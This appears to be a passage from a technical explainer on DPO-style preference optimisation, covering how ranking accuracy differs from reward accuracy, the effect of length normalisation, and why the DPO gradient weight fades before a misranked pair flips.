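# Ranking accuracy and reward margin in preference optimisation: why some training losses correct wrongly ordered pairs faster than others

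## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and two ways to score a pair

Preference optimisation methods train a language model on comparisons between responses. This stage usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers. Each preference pair in the training data consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w ("winner") and a dispreferred response y_l ("loser"). The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, compared with a frozen reference model, which is normally the model as it stood when this stage of training began. Because DPO measures only the change in relative probability from the reference model, it can score a pair as correct while the trained model still gives y_l the higher probability.

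### From comparisons to a reward

Preference labels come from people or from other models. When several raters compare the same two responses, the majority decides which one becomes y_w. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that most datasets either use a single rater or release only the aggregated label, so training treats a near tie and a unanimous verdict the same way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pairwise comparisons in general are simple but may hide how strong a preference is.

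Labels from models are cheaper than labels from people. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure in *Apertus 1.5*, a report on a family of open Swiss models. They collected responses from 24 models of very different sizes and had another model score each response from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each prompt, they then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

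To learn from such pairs, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring y_w depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability.

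Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this assumption in two steps. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, take InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in March 2022, as the canonical case. Developers first train a separate reward model, by minimising −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over the pairs. The language model then writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

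average reward − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the responses that π_θ generates. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they differ more, so the penalty limits how far π_θ drifts from its starting point. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

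### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that a single loss on preference pairs can replace the reward model and reinforcement learning. Lambert derives that loss in four steps in *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training.

The first step solves the penalised objective exactly. With some rearrangement, maximising it turns out to be the same as minimising the divergence between the policy (the usual name for the model in reinforcement learning) and a reweighted copy of the reference model. A divergence is smallest when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is that reweighted copy:

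π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

The policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the response's reward. Lowering β makes this factor grow faster with reward, so the policy can move further from the reference. Z(x) rescales the resulting products so that they sum to one. Computing Z(x) is infeasible in practice because it requires summing over every possible response.

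The second step solves the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The third step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the β log Z(x) term is the same in both rewards and cancels. Only log-probabilities remain, and these can be computed from the two models. Finally, the model in training replaces π_best, and the negative log-likelihood of the recorded preferences becomes the DPO loss, which training minimises.

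The loss contains four log-probabilities, two responses under two models. The usual presentation groups them by response. Chen and colleagues also group them by model, which makes the part played by the reference easier to see:

Δθ = log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)

Δref = log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)

DPO loss = −log σ( β(Δθ − Δref) )

Δθ is the policy log-ratio and Δref is the reference log-ratio. The quantity inside σ, β(Δθ − Δref), is the reward margin. Δref is fixed for each pair because the reference model is frozen.

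Training normally starts with π_θ identical to π_ref, so every pair begins with a reward margin of zero and a loss of log 2, about 0.69, whether or not the reference model ranks it correctly. The loss on a pair then falls whenever Δθ rises, regardless of the sign of Δθ or the absolute probability of either response. Lambert warns that the loss can therefore fall while y_w becomes less probable, as long as y_l loses probability faster.

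In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 conversation, Timbers observes that DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes after DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Lambert, who also worked on the open Olmo 3 model, expects DPO still to help teams that are starting with a simpler recipe. Some open models with technical reports from 2026, including Apertus 1.5 and the Mistral models in *Ministral 3*, were still trained with DPO. Most of this was online DPO, in which the model being trained writes new responses and a judge or reward model ranks them.

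### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

*Reward accuracy* is the share of pairs with a positive reward margin, which means that the probability of y_w relative to y_l is higher under the trained model than under the reference model. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs with a positive Δθ, which means that the trained model gives y_w more probability than y_l.

A pair is misranked when Δθ is below zero. If Δref is below zero, the reference model misranks the pair, and the reference error c = −Δref is the size of that mistake. A flip is a change in the sign of Δθ during training, from negative to positive unless stated otherwise.

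Take a pair with Δref = −20 and β = 0.1. The reference model gives the worse response about 485 million times the probability of the better one. That sounds absurd, but a response's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens (the word-pieces in which a model reads and writes), so a disadvantage of 0.1 per token over 200 tokens is enough. Now suppose that training raises Δθ from −20 to −12. The reward margin is

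0.1 × (−12 − (−20)) = +0.8.

The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.37. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 0.8 means that a rater would choose y_w 69% of the time, so reward accuracy counts the pair as correct. But Δθ is still −12, which means the trained model gives y_l roughly 160,000 times the probability of y_w, so ranking accuracy counts the pair as wrong.

The two measures can disagree in the other direction as well. Some combinations at β = 0.1:

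| Δref | Δθ | Reward margin | Reward order | Model's own order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −12 | +0.8 | correct | wrong |
| −20 | +3 | +2.3 | correct | correct |
| −20 | −25 | −0.5 | wrong | wrong |
| +20 | +12 | −0.8 | wrong | correct |

In the last row the reference model already had the pair right by a wide margin, and training eroded the lead without reversing it.

Disagreement of the first kind is common in practice. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-labelled preferences, and then checked the training pairs themselves. Among the pairs whose DPO rewards stood in the right order, almost half had the wrong order by likelihood. (They measured likelihood per token, a choice that matters, as the next part explains.)

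The choice of measure depends on what the model is for. Chen and colleagues favour ranking accuracy because people sample text from π_θ, not from the ratio of π_θ to π_ref. They do not offer it as a measure of model quality, though. A model could become very good at classifying preference pairs and still write poor text. Reward accuracy is also useful. In the derivation, the log-ratio to the reference is the reward, up to a term that cancels, and the reference model's own probabilities reflect much besides quality, such as how common a phrasing is. A positive reward margin on a misranked pair may mean that the model has learned the preference correctly but has not yet reversed its initial ranking. In Chen and colleagues' DPO runs, the model seldom went on to reverse it.

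Both accuracies are estimated from a finite sample, so small differences in them may be noise. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, defines the same kind of agreement for any score a model can assign to a response and calculates how many pairs are needed to estimate it. At 95% confidence, 738 independently drawn pairs are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points, and 4,612 are enough to estimate it to within two.

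### How length can change the verdict

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each at most one, so long responses tend to have low probabilities regardless of quality. Length normalisation divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, and this can reverse the ranking of the two responses in a pair.

Suppose y_w has 100 tokens and a total log-probability of −100, while y_l has 40 tokens and a total log-probability of −60. The total for y_w is 40 lower, so the model misranks the pair when scored by totals. Dividing each total by its length gives −1.0 per token for y_w and −1.5 for y_l, so the same model ranks the pair correctly by 0.5 when scored per token.

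Published accuracies depend on this choice. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of preference comparisons, Chen and colleagues measured a ranking accuracy of 42% for Zephyr-7B-DPO using raw log-probabilities and 54% using log-probabilities per token. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, scored 40% and 53%. Chen and colleagues point out that preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers the raw accuracy. A raw accuracy below 50% is therefore weak evidence that a model has learnt to prefer the rejected responses.

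Researchers disagree about which version is right. Meng and colleagues argue for the per-token average because it is close to the quantity that guides generation, and because training on raw sums pushes a model to inflate the probability of long sequences when y_w is the longer response. Chen and colleagues answer that nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood, so an accuracy based on it may mean little in practice. Both points seem fair. The raw sum gives the probability that ordinary sampling produces that exact response, while the average compares texts of unequal length more fairly but does not correspond to a sampling probability. Here Δθ and ranking accuracy refer to raw sums unless marked "per token".

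The problem affects the reward margin less, because π_θ and π_ref score the same tokens and much of the effect of length cancels in the subtraction. Some of it remains, and some developers also normalise inside the DPO loss, dividing each response's log-ratio to the reference by that response's length. This changes the scale of β. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, gives β = 5 for its length-normalised DPO. Xu and colleagues used β = 25 for theirs and β = 0.1 in their later online stage. For a response of 250 tokens, β = 25 on the average per-token log-ratio is equivalent to β = 0.1 on the sum.

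Normalisation also affects what "reward accuracy" means from one paper to the next. SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, has no reference model, and its reward is β times the average log-probability. Reward accuracy is therefore the same as per-token ranking accuracy for a SimPO model but not for a DPO model, so a chart comparing the two methods' "reward accuracy" compares two different quantities.

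### Three meanings of "margin"

The word "margin" is also confusing. The reward margin, β(Δθ − Δref), is a measured quantity that starts at zero and changes as the model trains.

A target margin is the lead that the developer chooses to require of the preferred response. SimPO subtracts a constant γ inside σ, so the preferred response has to lead by γ, not just by more than zero, before the loss treats the pair as comfortably ordered. Offset DPO, a variant that Lambert describes, sets the required lead separately for each pair and makes it larger where the preference is stronger.

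The third meaning is the quality gap between the two responses in the data, before any training. Xu and colleagues widen it deliberately by pairing the best response with the worst. Lambert cites work on "delta learning" which holds that this gap matters more than which models wrote the responses; one recipe takes y_w from a model with 32 billion parameters and y_l from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. A wide quality gap implies nothing about Δref. The reference model may well give a bad answer far more probability than a good one, perhaps because the bad answer is short or uses stock phrases, and DPO then starts with a large reference error on a pair that raters would find easy to order.

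### Win rate

All of these quantities score responses that already exist in a dataset, whereas win rate scores responses that the model generates. A judge compares the model's answer to each prompt with a baseline model's answer, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the model wins. Chen and colleagues call human judges the gold standard but note their cost, and most papers use another language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts, uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge.

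Judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate beside the raw one. The correction can be large. Meng and colleagues list a raw win rate of 37.9% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained with DPO, against 29.1% for Claude 3 Opus, a much stronger model that wrote shorter answers. After length control the two were nearly equal, at 40.3% and 40.5%. Win rate is the closest of these measures to what users see. Ranking accuracy does not reliably track it, because Chen and colleagues found that the two rose together only while the trained model stayed close to the reference.

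## How often training corrects a misranked pair

In May 2024, Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of publicly released language models and found that most of the preference-tuned ones scored below 60% on common datasets. They then trained their own models with DPO and found that few misranked pairs changed order. There is little comparable later work.

### Released models before and after tuning

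Chen and colleagues scored a random sample of 1,000 examples from each dataset. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers chose between two chatbot answers. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) consists of pairs of Reddit comments, and the preferred comment is the one that gained more upvotes despite appearing later. The table gives ranking accuracy on the test splits for four models before and after tuning.

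| Models compared | HH-RLHF, raw | HH-RLHF, per token | SHP, raw | SHP, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, supervised → DPO | 46.2% → 46.5% | 49.5% → 50.9% | 23.5% → 23.4% | 43.9% → 42.5% |
| Tulu 2 7B, supervised → DPO | 46.7% → 46.1% | 51.8% → 51.4% | 23.4% → 23.4% | 44.4% → 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, pretrained → Chat | 46.3% → 46.2% | 52.1% → 52.0% | 23.8% → 23.1% | 44.9% → 43.9% |
| Gemma 7B, pretrained → Instruct | 46.5% → 46.7% | 51.9% → 52.5% | 24.2% → 24.2% | 43.0% → 44.1% |

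The first two rows show the effect of DPO alone, while the last two also include the effect of supervised fine-tuning. No accuracy changes by more than 1.4 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 pairs has a 95% margin of error of about three points, so the table shows no detectable change.

This is weaker evidence against DPO than it looks, because Zephyr's DPO stage used a different dataset, UltraFeedback, so its row shows how well the training carried over to unfamiliar pairs. Chen and colleagues also tested Zephyr on UltraFeedback, but there the model had to put all four responses to a prompt in the right order, which random guessing achieves about 4% of the time. Zephyr's accuracy rose from 1.5% to 1.8%, or from 2.7% to 3.5% with per-token likelihoods. These figures are not comparable with accuracies on pairs.

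The raw accuracies also depend little on the model. On the training split of HH-RLHF, all 14 models that Chen and colleagues tested, from GPT-2 (2019) to Gemma 7B, ranked between 46.0% and 47.0% of pairs correctly. GPT-2 does as well as a far more capable model, so something other than judgment of quality probably decides most of the raw rankings, and response length is the obvious candidate.

Ranking accuracy is not always low. On a synthetic dataset, Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, the supervised Zephyr model already ranked 78.9% of pairs correctly, and DPO again made little difference, raising this to 79.6%. Supervised training on the preferred responses alone did not raise ranking accuracy much either. Chen and colleagues did not find this surprising, because such training gives the model no information about which of two responses is better.

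### The flip experiment

The total number of correctly ranked pairs could stay stable even if training corrected many pairs and spoiled about as many others. To check for this, Chen and colleagues tracked individual pairs through training. They used supervised fine-tuning on HH-RLHF to prepare GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, then trained each model with DPO on the same dataset, using three random seeds per model. For the two smaller models, they also searched over learning rates, batch sizes and values of β from 0.01 to 10, so a single poor setting is unlikely to explain the result.

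They then took a random sample of 1,000 training pairs and sorted it into four groups, according to whether the reference model ranked a pair correctly and whether the model in training now did:

- wrong before, right now (a correction)
- wrong before, wrong now
- right before, right now
- right before, wrong now (a loss)

They repeated the sorting as training went on, so a pair could move from one group to another.

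The main comparison uses the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, measured on pairs held out of training. After that checkpoint the validation loss rises, which usually means the model has begun to overfit its training data. In the Pythia run that Chen and colleagues present in detail, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs were ranked correctly by that checkpoint. The average loss had fallen throughout, and most of the growth in reward margin was on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. Chen and colleagues report that the main results held for all three models.

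The released Pythia 2.8B misranks 53.4% of the HH-RLHF training pairs. If the fine-tuned reference model misranked a similar share, the sample contained about 534 misranked pairs, and DPO had corrected fewer than 54 of them. Ranking accuracy could then have risen by about five points at most, even if no correctly ranked pair had become misranked.

Training also caused some correctly ranked pairs to become misranked. Chen and colleagues plot this fourth group's share of the sample over time but do not state a number for it. The average loss fell and the average reward margin rose steadily in every group except this one. A pair's own DPO update always pushes Δθ upwards, so these reversals must come from updates on other pairs, or from update steps large enough to have unintended effects.

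Training for longer corrected more pairs. GPT-2 and Pythia went through the data five times, although most of their runs reached the lowest validation loss after the first pass. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only far beyond that point. The models could therefore correct many more of the training pairs, but only after the point where training usually stops.

The size of the reference error strongly affected whether training corrected a pair. At the best checkpoint, the pairs that the model ranked correctly were mostly those that the reference model had already ranked correctly. Chen and colleagues also derive how low the loss on a misranked pair must fall before its ranking flips. When the reference error is large, this loss is very small. When they looked through examples, the pairs with the largest errors were much longer than the easy ones, and the easy ones tended to have a preferred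 response that was plainly better. This was not a controlled comparison, but the difference in length fits the role of length in the raw accuracies.

Chen and colleagues state two main limits: they trained on a single dataset because of the cost, and their analysis describes the pairs used in training, so it provides little evidence about other data. They expected, on theoretical grounds, that the result would generalise, but wanted others to check it. HH-RLHF may also be unusually hard, because its labels come from individual crowdworkers and some of the pairs that DPO failed to flip may have been mislabelled.

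### Later measurements

Work from 2025 and 2026 often cites the experiment but seldom repeats it. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) base a new loss on the finding that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, but they do not count flips themselves. They describe the finding as a failure to correct wrong rankings that the implicit reward model made before training. But every pair has a reward margin of exactly zero at that point, so the implicit reward does not rank either response above the other. Chen and colleagues instead counted errors in the reference model's probabilities. In their own analysis, Liu and colleagues call a pair incorrect when its reward margin is negative, which picks out a different set of pairs.

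*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a repeat. Yuan and colleagues used raw log-probabilities to measure how often reference models misrank the roughly 61,000 UltraFeedback training pairs. They compared three versions of Llama 3 8B: the pretrained model, a supervised model, and the supervised model after further training with SimPO. The stronger versions misranked fewer pairs, but even the SimPO-trained one misranked about 45%, so a better reference model leaves much of the problem in place. They scored the same pairs before and after SimPO and could have made a four-group count, but they report only the overall distribution for each model.

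The researchers also tracked ranking accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs during training. Starting from the supervised Llama 3 8B model, they ran one pass of DPO with β = 0.01 and one pass of their own loss, HyPO, which ignores the reference model on pairs the reference model misranks. DPO finished at 55.9% and HyPO at 60.4%. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response to DPO raised its accuracy only to 56.3%. The DPO and HyPO runs shared a starting model and settings, so the 4.5-point gap is reasonable evidence that the loss matters. However, each total comes from a single run, and the gap doesn't distinguish correcting more misranked pairs from misranking fewer pairs that were initially correct.

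DPO's updates on a misranked pair weaken once Δθ has risen above the reference model's value, even if y_l is still the more probable response. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. They averaged Δθ over the held-out pairs that the reference model misranks. This average rose faster and further under HyPO than under DPO, but it doesn't show how many pairs became correctly ranked. Suppose five pairs all start at Δθ = −10. If each rises to −2, the average is −2 and no pair has been corrected. If one rises to +30 and the other four stay at −10, the average is again −2, but one pair has been corrected.

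The widest comparison of losses comes from Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*. AMaPO is a variant of SimPO that sets a larger target margin for pairs the model currently ranks badly. Deng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback prompts in two ways. The "Base" models first went through supervised fine-tuning and then learned from the dataset's existing pairs. The "Instruct" models learned from new pairs made from their own responses, which a reward model had ranked. Ranking accuracy on pairs like those in training came out as follows:

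| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 69.7% | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 64.7% | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 82.2% | 81.4% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79.2% | 84.5% | 84.0% |

DPO trails by 8 to 13 points on the Base models and by much less on the Instruct models. The comparison leaves out the starting models, so it does not even show the net number of corrections.

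These accuracies are also much higher than those Yuan and colleagues report. For a Llama 3 8B model trained with SimPO, Deng and colleagues report that 78% of UltraFeedback pairs are ranked correctly, while Yuan and colleagues report about 55%. The two groups scored different sets of pairs, but length normalisation probably explains more of the gap. Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by raw likelihood, but wrongly treat the sign of SimPO's per-token score as equivalent to it. If they used the per-token score for SimPO and AMaPO, their table measures those methods, but perhaps not DPO, by the quantity they optimise.

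Deng and colleagues also give some idea of which errors remain by testing models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates the quality of a response from its style. The DPO-trained Llama 3 8B Base model ranked 91.6% of pairs correctly when the better response also had the better style, but only 15.0% when it had the worse style. The SimPO-trained model ranked 87.5% and 23.3% correctly. Both models misranked most pairs in which the worse response had the better style, and the choice of loss made a modest difference to how many.

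*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) measures changes pair by pair in models that go through two DPO stages with different goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. When harmlessness came second, the margin grew on only 39.3% of the held-out pairs during that stage. According to the paper, a model can keep its overall accuracy while a meaningful subset of pairs changes. The paper measures changes in margin rather than order, so it does not show how many pairs flipped either.

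The best direct evidence on how often training flips a pair's ranking is still a 2024 experiment on models that were modest even then. Later work makes it likely that misranking persists in Llama 3 and Mistral models, and that losses differ in how much of it they remove. It remains unknown how many misranked pairs SimPO, HyPO or AMaPO corrects, and how many correctly ranked pairs each one reverses.

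### What a training log leaves out

The usual logs from a DPO run contain the loss, the average reward margin and the reward accuracy. All three depend on Δθ − Δref, whereas a flip depends on the sign of Δθ alone. For two of the four groups, the order before and after training does fix the sign of the reward margin:

| Reference model's order | Trained model's order | Reward margin | Loss on the pair |
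|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | always positive | below 0.69 |
| wrong | wrong | either sign | either side of 0.69 |
| right | right | either sign | either side of 0.69 |
| right | wrong | always negative | above 0.69 |

Every correction therefore counts towards reward accuracy, but a misranked pair can also count without being corrected. Suppose that training with β = 0.1 raises Δθ by 8 on every pair. Each reward margin is then 0.8, the loss is 0.37 and reward accuracy is 100%. The logs would show these same values whether the reference errors were all smaller than 8, so that every misranked pair flipped, or all larger than 8, so that none did.

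A pair that loses its correct order during training must have a negative reward margin, so if reward accuracy on a set of pairs is 95%, at most 5% of them can have lost their correct order. High reward accuracy puts no useful lower limit on how many misranked pairs training corrects.

Logging ranking accuracy as well helps, but it shows only the net change in correctly ranked pairs. If the reference model ranks 460 of 1,000 pairs correctly and the trained model ranks 500 correctly, training may have corrected 40 of the 540 misranked pairs without misranking any others, a correction rate of 7%. It could also have corrected 140 and misranked 100 that were previously correct, a correction rate of 26%.

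### Making the four-group count

Counting corrected pairs takes little compute. Before training, an evaluator can choose a fixed sample of pairs and compute Δref for each, excluding prompt tokens. At each checkpoint, the evaluator computes Δθ on the same pairs in the same way and compares its sign with that of Δref. The two values should match on every pair at step zero, and a mismatch suggests a mistake in formatting or scoring.

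The standard DPO code in trl, a widely used open-source training library, already computes both log-ratios, and Yuan and colleagues implemented HyPO by changing only how the code combines them. The fixed sample still needs a separate evaluation at each checkpoint. In a single pass through the data, the training code computes each pair's values only once, just before the model updates on that pair, so values saved from the training batches don't show how the pair's values change afterwards.

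The correction rate is the share of initially misranked pairs that training corrects, and the loss rate is the share of initially correct pairs that become misranked. Dividing by the whole sample instead would make both rates depend on how good the reference model was. With 534 initially misranked pairs and a correction rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points, before allowing for differences between seeds.

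A few choices can change the answer considerably:

- **Checkpoint.** Chen and colleagues would have reported far more corrections had they used the end of the fifth pass. A comparison of losses should fix the stopping rule in advance, and since the validation losses of DPO and SimPO are on different scales, it should also report the counts after equal amounts of training.
- **Length.** Raw and per-token scores can put the same pair in different groups, so it is worth making the count both ways.
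- **Size of the reference error.** A pair with Δref = −0.5 may flip through small random changes, while one at −50 needs a large, sustained push. Two datasets with the same share of misranked pairs can give very different correction rates for this reason alone, and sorting the pairs into bands by c makes the difference visible.
- **Training or held-out pairs.** Corrections on training pairs show whether the loss can fix the errors it works on directly. Corrections on held-out pairs show whether the change generalises.

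Averages within the four groups can also mislead because membership changes between checkpoints. A pair that flips leaves the "still wrong" group, where it often had one of the highest values of Δθ. The average of the remaining pairs can then fall even though no pair has become worse. Tracking all the initially misranked pairs as one fixed set avoids this.

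## Why the DPO update fades before a pair flips

In the flip experiment, DPO corrected fewer than one misranked pair in ten by the best checkpoint, and large reference errors were the hardest to correct. This is in large part because the DPO loss shrinks a pair's update as its reward margin grows. A misranked pair changes order only when its margin reaches βc, and by then the update may be a small fraction of its starting size.

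### The size of an update

Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Differentiating the DPO loss on one pair gives

gradient = −β · σ(−reward margin) · ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ),

where ∇ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to every parameter. The bracket on the right is the gradient of Δθ, the direction that raises y_w relative to y_l most quickly. Training steps against the gradient of the loss, so a small step on a pair always raises that pair's Δθ. The factor β is the same for all pairs. What remains is σ(−reward margin), the gradient weight. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is the only part of the formula that involves the reference model.

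Every reward margin starts at zero, so every weight starts at σ(0) = 1/2, whether the reference model ranks the pair correctly by 50 or misranks it by 50. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), a paper on the choice of dispreferred responses, describes how the weight then falls continuously as the margin grows.

Kruzhilov (2026) tested the starting value in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. If the weight is 1/2 everywhere, the first gradient divided by β should be the same for every β. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, with β ranging from 0.0005 to 0.01. The ratio varied by only about 2% over that twentyfold range.

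A misranked pair flips when Δθ reaches zero. Its reward margin is then β(0 − Δref) = βc, where c is the reference error, so its weight is σ(−βc). The weight starts at 0.5. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.119 by the flip if c is 20, and to 0.0067, about one seventy-fifth of its starting value, if c is 50.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of the loss without the weight can make the language model degenerate. A constant weight would keep separating pairs that the model already tells apart easily. The fading weight limits this, but it also slows the correction of misranked pairs because it depends on how far Δθ has moved, not on its current value.

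### The loss at which a pair flips

Chen and colleagues express the condition for a correct ranking in terms of the loss. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a pair with Δref = −c. It states that the trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if the DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). (The theorem counts an exact tie as correct.)

The proof takes three steps:

1. Replacing Δref with −c turns the loss into −log σ( β(Δθ + c) ).
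2. This expression falls strictly as Δθ rises, because σ is an increasing function and −log is a decreasing one.
3. At Δθ = 0 the loss is exactly −log σ(βc). A loss at or below that value therefore means that Δθ is at or above zero, and the reverse holds too.

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. The table shows how far the loss has to fall for three sizes of reference error.

| βc | Reference error c if β = 0.1 | Loss at the flip | Gradient weight at the flip |
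|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

The last two columns converge because the loss on a pair equals −log(1 − weight), which is close to the weight itself when the weight is small. So a pair with a very low loss always gets a very small update, and a pair that needs a loss of 0.0067 must go through a long stretch of tiny updates to reach it.

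The theorem also covers pairs that the reference model ranks correctly, for which c is negative. The threshold is then above 0.693, and the pair keeps its correct order as long as its loss stays below the threshold. With β = 0.1 and Δref = +20, the threshold is 2.13. Chen and colleagues separately prove a simpler version, that if the reference model ranks a pair correctly and the loss is at most 0.6, the trained model also ranks it correctly.

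Since the threshold depends on βc, the same loss can correspond to different amounts of correction in runs with different values of β. A loss of 0.127 means that Δθ has risen by 20 if β = 0.1 and by 200 if β = 0.01, so the model with the smaller β would have corrected far larger reference errors. In an example from Kruzhilov, two models trained on UltraFeedback with β at 0.01 and 0.02, and with learning rates adjusted to compensate, had almost identical validation losses. But their KL divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about three, and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

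The theorem translates a condition on Δθ into a condition on the loss. By itself, it doesn't establish the conclusion Chen and colleagues draw from it, that even mild errors in the reference model can make correction virtually impossible. A loss threshold that looks minute may still correspond to a modest reward margin. A margin of 5 is enough for the last row of the table. Whether that margin is hard to reach depends on how fast training raises it.

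### How long a flip takes

We can calculate the speed exactly for one pair trained alone under gradient flow, the limit in which training steps are so small that the parameters change continuously. We write m for the reward margin and t for training time.

1. The parameters move against the gradient of the loss, so they change at the rate β · σ(−m) · ∇Δθ.
2. Δθ therefore rises at the rate β · σ(−m) · a, where a is the squared length of ∇Δθ. The quantity a describes how sensitive Δθ is to changes in the parameters. Assume for now that it stays constant.
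3. The reward margin is β times Δθ plus a constant, so it rises β times as fast: dm/dt = β²a · σ(−m) = β²a / (1 + e^m).
4. Rearranging gives (1 + e^m) dm = β²a dt. Integrating from m = 0 at t = 0 gives m + e^m − 1 = β²a · t.

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, obtain the same solution in a different notation, with a absorbed into the unit of time. They use it to study how margins grow over a whole run. The flip time follows from it directly, because a misranked pair flips when m = βc:

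flip time = ( βc + e^(βc) − 1 ) / (β²a).

The next table gives the result in units of 1/(β²a). For comparison, the last column shows how long the flip would take if the weight stayed at 1/2.

| βc | Flip time under DPO | Flip time with the weight held at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 4 |
| 5 | 152 | 10 |

A tenfold increase in the reference error multiplies the flip time by about 133. The longer distance accounts for a factor of ten, and the fading weight for the remaining factor of about 13. The update slows as the pair approaches the flip, so when βc = 5, the first half of the distance takes only 9% of the flip time.

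The reference error c doesn't appear in steps 1 to 4, so two pairs with the same a have the same reward margin at every moment, even if the reference model ranks one correctly and badly misranks the other. A larger reference error only raises the margin at which the pair flips, without slowing the margin's growth. The fading weight therefore can't explain on its own why Chen and colleagues found that margins grew mostly on pairs the reference model already ranked correctly. Differences in a between pairs could explain it, as could the effect that updating on one pair has on others, or changes in which pairs belong to each group.

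Late in training, e^m dominates the formula, so the reward margin m grows roughly as the logarithm of training time. Training ten times as long then adds about 2.3 to m. At β = 0.1, this is enough to flip pairs whose reference error is about 23 larger. If training stops when the validation loss is lowest, many pairs will not have had enough time to flip, which fits the finding that most corrections came far beyond that point.

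### The choice of β

The unit 1/(β²a) depends on β, so the table compares pairs within a run, not runs with different values of β. For a pair with a given reference error c, the formula gives the shortest flip time when βc = 2. When c = 20, the flip takes 839 units of 1/a at β = 0.1. It takes 1,838 at β = 0.025, because every update is smaller, and 2,439 at β = 0.25, because the weight fades sooner.

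No single β suits every pair. A value that is best for a reference error of 20 is too large for an error of 100 and too small for an error of 5. Kruzhilov found a similar compromise for the whole model. In the HelpSteer3 runs, which used plain stochastic gradient descent, the final KL divergence from the reference model was largest at an intermediate β, reaching 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 compared with 0.54 at β = 0.01. With a very small β the model hardly moved, although a smaller β is usually described as allowing the model to move further.

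To explain the pattern, Kruzhilov supposes that updates on a pair stop mattering once β times the gradient weight falls below some tolerance τ. The tolerance stands in for noise, the decay of the learning rate and the end of training. Under this assumption Δθ can rise by at most

(1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 ),

and a misranked pair with a larger reference error never flips. If τ were 0.001, the limit would be 19 at β = 0.3, 46 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01. Once β is as low as 2τ, even the starting update is too small to count, and no pair moves. The real τ depends on the training setup, so these are illustrations and not recommended settings.

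A developer can compensate for a small β by raising the learning rate in proportion to 1/β. In the single-pair calculation, this removes the slowdown caused by a small β, so lowering β always makes the pair flip sooner. Kruzhilov proposes making the same correction in the loss itself by dividing it by β.

### What the calculation leaves out

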